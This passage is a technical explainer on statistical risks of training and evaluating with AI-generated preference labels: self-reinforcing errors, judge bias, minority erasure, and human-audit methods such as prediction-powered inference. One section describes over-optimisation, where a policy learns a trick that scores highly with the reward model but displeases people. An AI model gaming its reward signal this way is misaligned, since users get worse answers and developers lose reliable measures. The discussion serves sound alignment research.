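Errors in inferred labels usually come from a single model, so they tend to be in the same direction instead of cancelling out. They can also go unnoticed for a long time if the developer asks people only about uncertain pairs.

### Errors that reinforce themselves

Suppose people prefer item B in two similar pairs, but a reward model gives item A an 80% chance of winning the first and a 70% chance of winning the second. The developer uses predictions above 75% as labels, retrains the model, and plans to ask people about any pair still below that threshold. For simplicity, assume that training on a label changes the score difference by five times the gap between the label and the prediction, and that the score differences for both pairs change by the same amount because they depend on the same weights.

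| | Confidence in A, first pair | Confidence in A, second pair | Pairs above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 70% | first only |
| After round 1 | 92% | 86% | both |
| After round 2 | 97% | 95% | both |

In round 1, the wrong label for the first pair adds 5 × 0.2 = 1 to both score differences. That lifts the second pair over the threshold, so the model labels it too in round 2, and the developer no longer plans to ask anyone about it. One human answer about the second pair at the start would have moved both differences by 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 in the other direction, reversing both predictions.

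In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of loop in three Qwen3 models learning to solve maths problems. Each model earned a reward whenever its answer matched the one it gave most often to the same problem. Performance improved at first and then collapsed, after a steady fall in the accuracy of the inferred labels. When the researchers left the wrong labels out of training, which they could do only because they had the correct answers, performance stayed stable. This is good evidence that the wrong labels caused the collapse.

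*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the accuracy falls because rewarding a popular wrong answer makes the model give it more often, which increases its share of the next vote. The paper also found that the most common answer was wrong much more often on harder problems, so this loop is most likely to start where the model most needs improvement.

Sampling more answers doesn't solve the problem. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, split the chance of a wrong majority label into two parts:

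chance of a wrong label = B + (1 − 2B)V

B is 1 if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. V is the chance that the sampled votes favour an answer other than the most likely one. More votes reduce V but don't change B. The table shows the chance of a wrong label for a question with two possible answers.

| Votes | Model is right 60% of the time | Model is right 40% of the time |
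|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 15 | 21% | 79% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% |

In both columns, the developer sees a split of roughly 60 to 40 and cannot tell from the votes which column applies. This is why Xu, Parmar and colleagues have an oracle check some of the confident labels in COACT. Wang, Wang and colleagues only try to limit the damage from V, but their method still matched or beat the strongest comparable one in 24 of 30 tests.

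Self-training can also reinforce correct predictions, as it probably did in He and colleagues' experiments, where accuracy rose in every round. The risk of reinforcing errors is greater when a model's errors cluster in one kind of pair.

Some wrong labels also do much more damage than others. Wang, Lu and colleagues measured how much each wrong label changed the training signal, and corrected only those with the largest effect. This improved performance more than any other rule they tried for choosing the same number of labels to correct, and the other rules didn't prevent the collapse. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a problem and five share the same wrong result. If two of the others are correct, training on the majority label discourages those correct answers, and the wrong label changes the signal nearly twice as much as when none of the eight is correct. Calculating the effect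 exactly requires the correct answer, so a developer has to predict the effect before paying for a label.

### Biases that more labels don't average out

Suppose people choose the longer of two answers half the time, but an AI judge chooses it 60% of the time. We want to estimate from labels how often people choose the longer answer. The expected squared error of an estimate is

bias² + variance / number of labels

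With 100,000 judge labels, the mean squared error is 0.1² + 0.24/100,000, or just over 0.01. With 25 human labels, it is 0 + 0.25/25, or exactly 0.01. So 25 human labels give as good an estimate as any number of labels from this judge.

| Judge's bias | Human labels as accurate as unlimited judge labels |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 25 |
| 5 percentage points | 100 |
| 2 percentage points | 625 |
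| 1 percentage point | 2,500 |

The table also provides the best argument for inferred labels. A developer who can afford 500 human labels would get a better estimate from a large number of judge labels if the judge's bias were two points or less. In *ABC-Align*, Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) derive the same trade-off for training, where bias is the difference between the directions in which inferred and human labels would push the model's weights. When they trained models, relying almost entirely on inferred labels gave the best accuracy if the labeller was unbiased, but a mixture of human and inferred labels worked better if it was biased.

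Real judges and reward models share some preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that they preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1% of the time. People may like structure too, so these figures don't measure bias by themselves. But training on such labels strongly rewards a policy for writing lists, whether or not a list suits the question.

Different judges can also share a bias. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, just over half of the mistakes on items that all nine judges got wrong were incorrect "contradiction" labels, though that label was correct for only 16.5% of all test items. Retraining the same judge with a new random seed is a weaker safeguard than adding a different model. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, two Qwen judges that differed only in their training seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average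 of 0.24 between different models.

Human labels can have the same weakness. The lawyers in the first section's example leaned heavily towards longer documents, and asking more lawyers with the same habit wouldn't have corrected for this. The preference for length is a bias if the developer wants the best legal work, but not if the aim is to predict what lawyers choose. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* traces the models' leanings to the preference data used to train them, so an AI judge may partly reproduce the habits of earlier labellers.

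### Unusual preferences and the PRISM finding

Inferring labels from a shared taste does the most harm to people who don't share it. Galatolo and Beloucif studied this with PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries that records each person's background. They grouped the conversations by location and age and compared a language model's activations for chosen and rejected answers.

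In pretrained models, the activations for chosen and rejected answers had clearly different centres. Alignment, the usual training to follow instructions and please users, made the distance between the centres much smaller or removed it. On the standard preference datasets, alignment instead increased the distance by up to 40%. Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that models aligned to one set of preferences can't recognise a different set and are unfit to label for people who hold it.

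That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The paper illustrates the PRISM result with a plot for one small model, Llama 3.2 1B, and its significance tests cover only the standard datasets. A two-dimensional plot can hide a difference that a probe using all the activations would find. The finding is a good reason to test an aligned judge on the people it will stand in for, but it doesn't show how often such a judge would be wrong.

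It also suggests a partial remedy, training the probe on a model that hasn't been through preference training. The researchers tried this kind of adaptation for people aged 18 to 24 in Africa. They trained a probe on 500 of the group's labels, used it to label about 27,000 pairs, and trained policies on those pairs. Six of the eight policies according to the paper's table, or seven according to its text, wrote answers closer to the group's own reference answers than policies trained directly on all the group's labels did. However, the researchers measured closeness with an embedding, which mostly captures similarity of style, and nobody from the group judged the answers.

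### How a minority disappears from the data

Inferred labels can erase a minority's preferences even when the model is well calibrated. Suppose 85% of a company's customers prefer short answers and 15% prefer detailed ones. The reward model has no information about which customer is asking, so it predicts "short" with 85% confidence, which matches the share of customers who prefer short answers. If the developer accepts every prediction above 80% confidence, all 10,000 comparisons are labeled "short".

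| Customers | Comparisons | Wrong inferred labels | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer short answers | 8,500 | 0 | 0% |
| Prefer detailed answers | 1,500 | 1,500 | 100% |
| All | 10,000 | 1,500 | 15% |

The overall error rate is what the developer expected, so checking the average would not reveal the problem. But the training data now contains no evidence that anyone wants detail. A model retrained on these labels will become almost certain that customers prefer "short", and the developer will have even less reason to ask the other customers.

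The first human labels may not represent the minority. If 1% of customers have an unusual need, 500 randomly chosen labels will include about five of theirs. Galatolo and Beloucif warn that a small sample may also come mainly from the most accessible or vocal members of a community, so that the probe applies those members' preferences to everyone else.

Collecting every label from people wouldn't guarantee the minority better answers. A reward model with one score per answer would still rank short answers higher, and a policy trained to maximise that score would write short answers for everybody. But human labels would preserve the disagreement. Even 100 randomly chosen labels would include about 15 votes for detail, which might prompt the developer to ask who cast them and to train a model that takes the customer into account.

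### Policies that leave the tested region

Developers usually test a reward model on answers from the starting policy. Training then changes the policy, and its new answers may be unlike anything in the test.

Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that earns a very high score even though people dislike it. A test on 500 random answers would miss the trick about 61% of the time. If the policy writes 16 answers to a question and the reward model picks the best, the chance that the winner uses the trick is 1.6%. With 1,000 answers to choose from, the chance is 63%. Reinforcement learning can take this problem, called over-optimisation, further because each reward makes the trick more common. A reward model that was correct on 99.9% of the original answers could be wrong about most of the trained policy's answers.

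Oh and colleagues found clear signs of this problem with DeBERTa, their weakest judge. Policies trained on DeBERTa's labels often beat the starting policy more than 90% of the time when DeBERTa judged them, while their average accuracy on standard tests fell by more than ten points. The problem was generally milder with Skywork, the stronger reward model. The choice of pairs sometimes mattered too. When Gemma 2B trained on harmlessness prompts with DeBERTa's labels, its test scores fell by an average of 12.4 points with random pairs and 0.4 points with the query rule, although the random runs varied widely.

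Inferred labels are especially vulnerable to exploitation by the policy because a developer can produce so many of them and train on them for so long. Training is meant to move the policy some way from its original answers, but fresh human labels on the new answers can show when the reward model has stopped being reliable. People also have weaknesses that a policy can learn to exploit, such as a preference for longer answers.

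### How choosing pairs can expose a judge's bias

A query rule also changes the data, even if the policy stays the same. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* that this change can expose errors that were harmless on the original data.

Suppose people don't care about length. An AI judge picks the longer answer 60% of the time on chat questions and 40% of the time on coding questions. If the dataset contains equal numbers of each, the judge picks the longer answer half the time, and a reward model trained on its labels correctly learns that length doesn't matter. If a query rule instead selects four chat pairs for every coding pair, the judge picks the longer answer in 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56% of them, so the reward model learns to add about 0.24 to the longer answer's score.

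Du and colleagues describe the effect with an average they call the residual exposure:

b = average of (judge's probability − people's probability) × x

where x is the difference between the two answers' features. In the example, x is 1 for length, and b is zero on the original data but 0.06 on the selected pairs. In general, the change in b is the average over the original data of

(w − 1) × (judge's probability − people's probability) × x

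where w is how many times more often a pair appears in the selection than in the original data. Here, w is 1.6 for chat and 0.4 for coding. The judge's error is +0.1 in the first case and −0.1 in the second, so the two halves contribute 0.03 each.

Calibrating the judge beforehand isn't enough to prevent this. Calibration makes the judge's errors average out at each confidence level on the original data, but the selected pairs may contain a different mix of errors.

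### Choosing pairs that separate preference from bias

To correct for the judge's bias, Du and colleagues estimate it together with people's preferences, and choose pairs that help distinguish the two. They call this method nuisance-adjusted optimal design (NAOD). "Nuisance" is statisticians' term for a quantity they must estimate but don't care about.

Suppose a judge responds to both quality and length, while people care only about quality. If the better answer is also the longer one in every pair, the judge's choices can't show which feature it is responding to. With one feature of each kind, the useful information about people's preferences is

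A − C²/D

A is the Fisher information that the judge's labels seem to give about quality, D is their information about the length bias, and C measures how much the two overlap. In a set of 100 pairs with predictions near 50%, each label adds 0.25 to both A and D, and either adds 0.25 to C or subtracts 0.25 from it.

| Pairs in which the better answer is longer | A | C | D | Useful information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
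| 100 of 100 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 80 of 100 | 25 | 15 | 25 | 16 |
| 50 of 100 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

NAOD ranks the last of the three selections highest, whereas a rule based only on A would rate them equally. NAOD also gives more weight to features that affect the policy's behaviour, and it counts any available human labels. These labels add to A but not to C, because the judge's bias doesn't affect them.

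The researchers tested the method on 49,635 human comparisons from Chatbot Arena, which 17 language models had also judged. They tried 15 budgets, each combining 32 to 512 human labels with 256 to 1,024 judge labels, and repeated every test on 15 random splits of the data. Policy regret is how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one, according to a reward model fitted to separate human labels. Every method that used judge labels corrected for the judge's bias in the same way at the end, so they differed only in how they chose the pairs for the judge.

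| Pairs for the judge | Policy regret (thousandths) | Accuracy on human choices |
|---|---|---|
| None (new human labels only) | 18.25 | 56.84% |
| Entropy rule | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Matched design that ignores bias | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |

NAOD's regret was 29.1% lower than that of the matched design, which uses the same rule without adjusting for bias, and 18.9% lower than that of D-optimal design. D-optimal design ignores the judge's bias but still halved the regret of random choice, so most of NAOD's improvement over random choice came from choosing informative pairs rather than from adjusting for bias. Accuracy differed very little between the methods, and NAOD's lead over random choice in accuracy could be due to chance.

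The entropy rule produced almost three times as much regret as random choice. Du and colleagues don't isolate the cause, but one likely reason is that pairs near 50% often differ little in their features, like the flats that differed by £10 and one minute, so each label provides little information about the weights.

In the top row, the few hundred human labels are unbiased but very noisy, and adding randomly chosen labels from a biased judge reduced regret by 73%. Biased labels can therefore be very useful when the developer knows enough about the bias to correct for it.

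To learn the bias, though, the researchers used 8,575 earlier comparisons with both human and judge labels. This was almost 17 times the largest budget for new human labels, and they didn't count it toward that budget. In a simulation with 960 new judge labels, NAOD did worse than the matched design when it had learned the bias from only 240 past comparisons. The two did equally well with 960 past comparisons, and NAOD did better with 1,920.

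The advantage also depends on the budget and the judge. With 1,024 judge labels, NAOD was no longer clearly better than D-optimal design at any human budget. Compared with the matched design, it helped most with the pretrained Llama 3 8B and two Dolphin models, whose biases were hard to separate from real preferences. For the four judges with at least 70 billion parameters, the gain could have been due to chance. All 17 judges are much weaker than current models, so the adjustment may matter less with a modern judge, unless the judge's bias resembles the preference the developer is trying to learn.

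### Errors that hardly affect the policy

Some errors, such as scoring every answer to a question one point too high, don't affect the policy. Errors of equal size can also do very different amounts of harm. Du and colleagues simulated judge errors in two directions and found that the loss to the policy grew with the square of the error in one direction, while even the largest errors in the other did comparatively little harm.

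In another of their simulations, people were evenly split on every pair, but the judge picked the first answer 60% of the time. A reward model fitted without correcting for this bias produced a policy loss about 39 times as large as one fitted with the correction. The usual formula had predicted the reverse, because it assumed that the judge's labels were unbiased and that omitting the correction would make the estimates more precise, so a developer who relied on it would have chosen the worse model.

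## Checking and correcting inferred labels with human samples

A developer who asks people only about pairs below a confidence threshold gets no human answers about the pairs above it. In the earlier calibration example, the model labelled 4,500 pairs above a threshold of 70%. If people labelled 100 of these, picked at random, they would disagree with the model on about 17 if it was calibrated and about 34 if it was overconfident, so the developer could usually tell whether to trust its confidence.

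The sample has to be random because its error rate is a fair estimate of the rate among all confident labels when every pair has the same chance of selection. COACT's distance rule selects confident labels that are probably wrong, so the high error rate among them is not a fair estimate of the overall rate.

Small samples often miss rare errors. If 5% of high-confidence inferred labels are wrong, having people label a random 60 of those comparisons gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If only one in 1,000 is wrong, people would need to label about 3,000 for the same chance.

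When a person disagrees with an inferred label, the model isn't always wrong, since people also disagree with one another. Asking several people about the same audited pair helps separate the model's errors from ordinary differences in taste.

### Correcting an average

Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, uses a small random sample of human labels to correct an average calculated from a large number of predictions:

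estimate = average prediction on all pairs + average of (human label − prediction) on the sampled pairs

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer a new policy's answer, A, to the old policy's answer, B. An AI judge picks A in 60% of 10,000 pairs. People then label 400 of the pairs, chosen at random, and disagree with the judge on 100. The judge picked A in 62 of those and B in 38. Counting A as 1 and B as 0, the average difference between the human label and the judge's is (38 − 62)/400, or −6 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 54%.

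The correction removes the judge's bias, but in this case it doesn't make the estimate more precise. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary between samples, is about 2.5 points, the same as with the 400 human labels alone. When the judge is wrong on a quarter of the pairs, the differences between its labels and the human labels vary about as much as the human labels do, so their average is just as hard to estimate.

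We can get a more precise estimate by applying only part of the adjustment. Suppose that, by chance, the judge prefers A in 62% of the 400 sampled pairs instead of 60%, and people prefer it in 56%. The sample seems to contain slightly too many good answers from the new policy, and the full formula corrects for this by lowering 56% to 54%. With a judge this unreliable, applying about half of that adjustment gives the most precise estimate, near 55%. The table shows both versions, assuming that the average correction stays at six points.

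| | Judge and people agree on 75% | Judge and people agree on 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error, human labels only | 2.5 points | 2.5 points |
| Standard error, full adjustment | 2.5 points | 1.6 points |
| Standard error, best partial adjustment | 2.2 points | 1.5 points |
| Value of the 400 labels, full adjustment | about 400 | about 940 |
| Value of the 400 labels, best partial adjustment | about 520 | about 1,050 |

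Correction matters even more when a developer compares several models, because the judge's bias may differ between them. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge can completely reverse a ranking. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. One model gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and another gets the same 80 plus 15 more. The judge counts the extra correct answers as mistakes, so it gives the first model 95 points and the second 85.

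### How much a judge can save

Extra judge labels eventually stop helping. Dorner and colleagues show that with n random human labels and any number of judge labels, no unbiased method can do better than

n / (1 − ρ²)

human labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and people's. In the example, ρ² is about 0.25 at 75% agreement and 0.64 at 90%. The 400 labels could therefore never be worth more than about 530 in the first case or 1,120 in the second.

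Their main theorem limits the saving to at most a factor of two if the judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model answers correctly. High agreement doesn't guarantee a large saving. If the model answers 90% of questions correctly, a judge that approves every answer agrees with people 90% of the time but provides no information. A more useful judge might reject all the wrong answers and an equal number of right ones. It would also agree with people 90% of the time, but each human label would be only as informative as 1.8 labels without the judge.

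The condition doesn't hold for the two policies above. The new policy wins 54% of comparisons, well below the 90% agreement rate in the last column of the table, so a saving of more than half is possible there.

Dorner and colleagues also calculated the limit for real data from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, in which experts choose between two chatbot answers. The factor stayed below two except when the best models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MMLU it was often far below two. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its final choices raised the factor, to slightly above two for one model that was five points less accurate than the judge. Today's judges are much stronger than the ones in these tests, but they also have to evaluate much stronger models.

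Human disagreement also limits ρ² for preference labels, and we can calculate the limit from the earlier formula for annotator agreement. If A wins about half the time and annotators are interchangeable, the highest possible ρ² is twice their agreement rate minus 1. Bai and colleagues measured 63% agreement, which gives a maximum of 0.26, so 400 labels can't be worth more than about 540, however good the judge is. The 90% column in the table is only possible if two people would agree on at least 82% of pairs.

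### Asking more often where the model is unsure

Dorner and colleagues' limits apply when every pair has the same chance of going to a person. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, let the chance vary, and correct for it with weights:

estimate = average over all pairs of [f + (y − f) × q/π]

Here f is the prediction, y is the human label, π is the chance of asking a person about the pair, and q is 1 if the developer asks and 0 otherwise. An answer about a pair with a 2% chance of selection stands for 50 similar pairs, so the difference between its label and its prediction counts 50 times. With 400 random labels from 10,000 pairs, π is always 4%, so each difference counts 25 times and the formula gives the same 54% as before.

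The best probability of asking a person about a pair is proportional to the typical size of the judge's error on it, which for two-way choices is the square root of the error rate. Suppose the judge's overall error rate is 25% because it is wrong on 5% of one group of 5,000 pairs and 45% of another group of 5,000. The second group's error rate is nine times as high, so its pairs should be three times as likely to go to a person, giving 100 labels from the first group and 300 from the second. The standard error falls from 2.5 to 2.2 points, which is about what 500 human labels would give without a judge.

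Zrnic and Candès report savings of over 80% in experiments on public opinion, census and protein data. Their baseline was random sampling without predictions, so the figure includes the benefits of both using predictions and choosing whom or what to ask about.

The formula works only if every pair has some chance of being selected. If the developer never asks about the 5,000 confident pairs, and all the judge's errors there favour A, the estimate stays 2.5 points too high no matter how many labels people give for the other half. The developer also has to record each pair's chance of selection before asking people, and can't do this with a rule that always takes the highest-scoring pairs.

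Collecting labels in rounds makes each pair's chance of selection harder to track. Kluger and Bates (2026) give weights for this case in *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference*. Their method lets the developer return to pairs skipped in earlier rounds after learning more about where the model goes wrong. Every unlabelled pair must still have a minimum chance of selection in each round.

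### When the model's confidence misleads

Giving a pair a very small chance of being selected for human labeling can be almost as harmful as giving it no chance. Suppose the judge's confidence is close to 100% on the first 5,000 pairs in the example, but it is wrong on 5% of them. The developer relies on that confidence and asks people about only one in 1,000 of these pairs, which gives 5 labels from that group and 395 from the other. Each difference in the confident group then counts 1,000 times, so a single disagreement moves the estimate by ten points. The standard error rises to 5.3 points, more than twice that of a simple random sample.

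Zrnic and Candès reduce this risk by mixing their rule with random choice. When the model is confident about a pair, an equal mixture raises the chance of asking a person from 0.1% to about 2%, which brings the standard error in the example back to 2.2 points. But the right mixture depends on how far the developer can trust the model's confidence.

*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) estimates the mixture from data. The method uses the first labels to estimate where the model makes errors, then chooses the mixture with the lowest worst-case variance, allowing for mistakes in that estimate. It stays close to random choice if the first labels give little information about the model's errors, and relies more on the error estimate as that estimate improves.

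In a test on survey answers about a presidential candidate, with a model trained on very little data, choosing by uncertainty gave less precise estimates than choosing at random, and the robust method gave more precise estimates than both. The researchers also used GPT-4o's stated confidence to choose which texts people would label for political leaning, politeness and misinformation. Relying on stated confidence alone often gave very imprecise estimates, while the robust method was essentially never worse than this or random choice. The method's theoretical guarantee applies only to large samples, and its results depend on how far off the developer assumes the error estimate could be.

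Even a good mixture may not be worth the effort, because Sfyraki and Wang found that choosing at random was about as precise, including in a test that used Zrnic and Candès's own code and survey data.

### Leaving out unhelpful predictions

The methods above determine which human labels to collect. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, instead choose which predictions to use, because bad predictions for one kind of pair can cancel the benefit of good predictions for another.

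Suppose half the pairs are chat questions, on which a judge agrees with people 80% of the time. The other half are coding questions, on which the judge agrees with people only 20% of the time because it prefers long answers that they dislike. Overall, the judge agrees with people on 50% of pairs and its labels have no correlation with theirs, so the best partial adjustment makes no use of the judge's labels. If the developer uses the judge only for chat, 400 human labels can be as useful as up to about 490 without the judge.

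The estimate stays unbiased because the developer leaves out the same kinds of predictions from both the sampled pairs and the full set. Xu and Sun prove that a simple filter reduces the variance by up to 16% in an artificial example with zero overall correlation. The developer has to learn from human labels which predictions to leave out, and a small sample may not show this clearly. Xu and Sun report that filtering reduced the need for expensive labels in simulations and in an evaluation of language models.

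### Limiting the errors in a whole dataset

Correcting the average leaves the individual labels unchanged. After the adjustment from 60% to 54%, about 2,500 of the judge's 10,000 labels still differ from what a person would say, and the developer doesn't know which ones. This doesn't matter for reporting how often the new policy wins, but it does matter for training a reward model on the labels.

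*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) describes a way to limit the number of wrong labels. The developer chooses a maximum error rate for the whole dataset, such as 5%, and the probability of meeting it, such as 95%. People label a random sample of all the pairs. For each possible threshold on the model's confidence, the developer counts the wrong predictions above it in the sample and calculates an upper bound on their share of the full dataset. The model labels as many of its most confident pairs as it can while keeping this bound within the maximum error rate, and people label the rest. Election officials use the same principle in risk-limiting audits, which check enough ballots by hand to support the announced result.

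The table shows the method applied to the 10,000 predictions from the calibration example, assuming that an audit of 500 pairs finds the expected number of errors.

| Labels the model fills in | Upper limit on errors if calibrated | Upper limit on errors if overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (95% confidence) | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| 2,500 (85% and above) | 4.0% | 9.6% |
| 4,500 (75% and above) | 9.7% | 17.8% |

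With a target of 5%, the developer would accept 2,500 inferred labels from the calibrated model and 1,000 from the overconfident one. The audit sets the threshold, so the developer doesn't have to know in advance whether the model is calibrated. If it is poorly calibrated, people have to label more comparisons, but the guarantee still holds.

The method saves little human labeling here, although Candès and colleagues report significant savings on text, images and protein structures. Including the audit, people would still label about 7,600 pairs in the calibrated case and 9,050 in the overconfident one. The method also treats every human answer as correct, so it sends the goldfish poems to people unless the developer leaves such pairs out first.

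A limit on the overall error rate also doesn't protect small minorities. If only 3% of customers wanted detailed answers, the dataset could meet the 5% target with all their labels wrong. Candès and colleagues discuss a related problem, in which a model is overconfident about one group of items and underconfident about another, so people spend time on labels the model already has right. They suggest adjusting the model's confidence separately for each group, which requires the developer to identify the groups and collect enough human labels from each.

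### Training on selected answers

The weights that correct an average can also be used in training. Zrnic and Candès extend their formula from averages to any model with a convex loss, meaning a training error with no local minimum above its lowest value. This covers the simplest reward model, a weighted sum of fixed features fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula. The developer calculates the loss on all the inferred labels, then corrects it with the weighted differences in loss between the human and inferred labels on the pairs that people labelled. But the method is designed to estimate the model's weights reliably rather than to make the best predictions, and its proofs don't cover retraining a whole language model. Another option is to estimate the judge's bias along with people's preferences, as Du and colleagues do.

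Weights can also correct a training set of only human labels, if a query rule selected the pairs. In the earlier example of a biased judge, picking four chat pairs for every coding pair led a reward model to favour longer answers. Human labels would have the same effect on a model with a single coefficient for length if people preferred longer chat answers and shorter code. Counting each chat pair 0.625 times and each coding pair 2.5 times makes the two types count equally in total again.

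A more flexible model could learn both preferences from either mixture, so the weights would correct little. They would still make training noisier, because a few coding labels would have large weights. By a standard formula for weighted samples, 100 labels with these weights are about as informative as 64 equally weighted ones.

Training data give a misleading picture of a model's errors because of overfitting as well as selection. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) separates the bias that comes from choosing unrepresentative data from overfitting bias, which arises because the model has already adapted to the data used to measure it. The two biases often have opposite effects. Suppose the average loss on all pairs is 0.5. Picking difficult pairs might raise the measured loss by 0.1 while overfitting lowers it by 0.1, leaving it at the correct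 value. Weights that remove only the selection bias would then make the measured loss 0.4, which is less accurate than the unweighted figure.

Farquhar and colleagues used this in 2021 to explain a mixed result. *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021) reports their finding that reweighting selected data improved models too simple to fit the data fully. With neural networks, which can fit almost anything, reweighting made no difference or made performance worse. Reward models built on language models can also fit almost anything, unless the developer trains only a small final layer.

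The explanation may be incomplete. The follow-up paper tested a type of neural network that overfits very little, so by this explanation reweighting should have helped, but it didn't. Neither result comes from preference comparisons. A developer who has kept some random human labels out of training can test whether the weights help by training the reward model with and without them and checking which version predicts those labels better.
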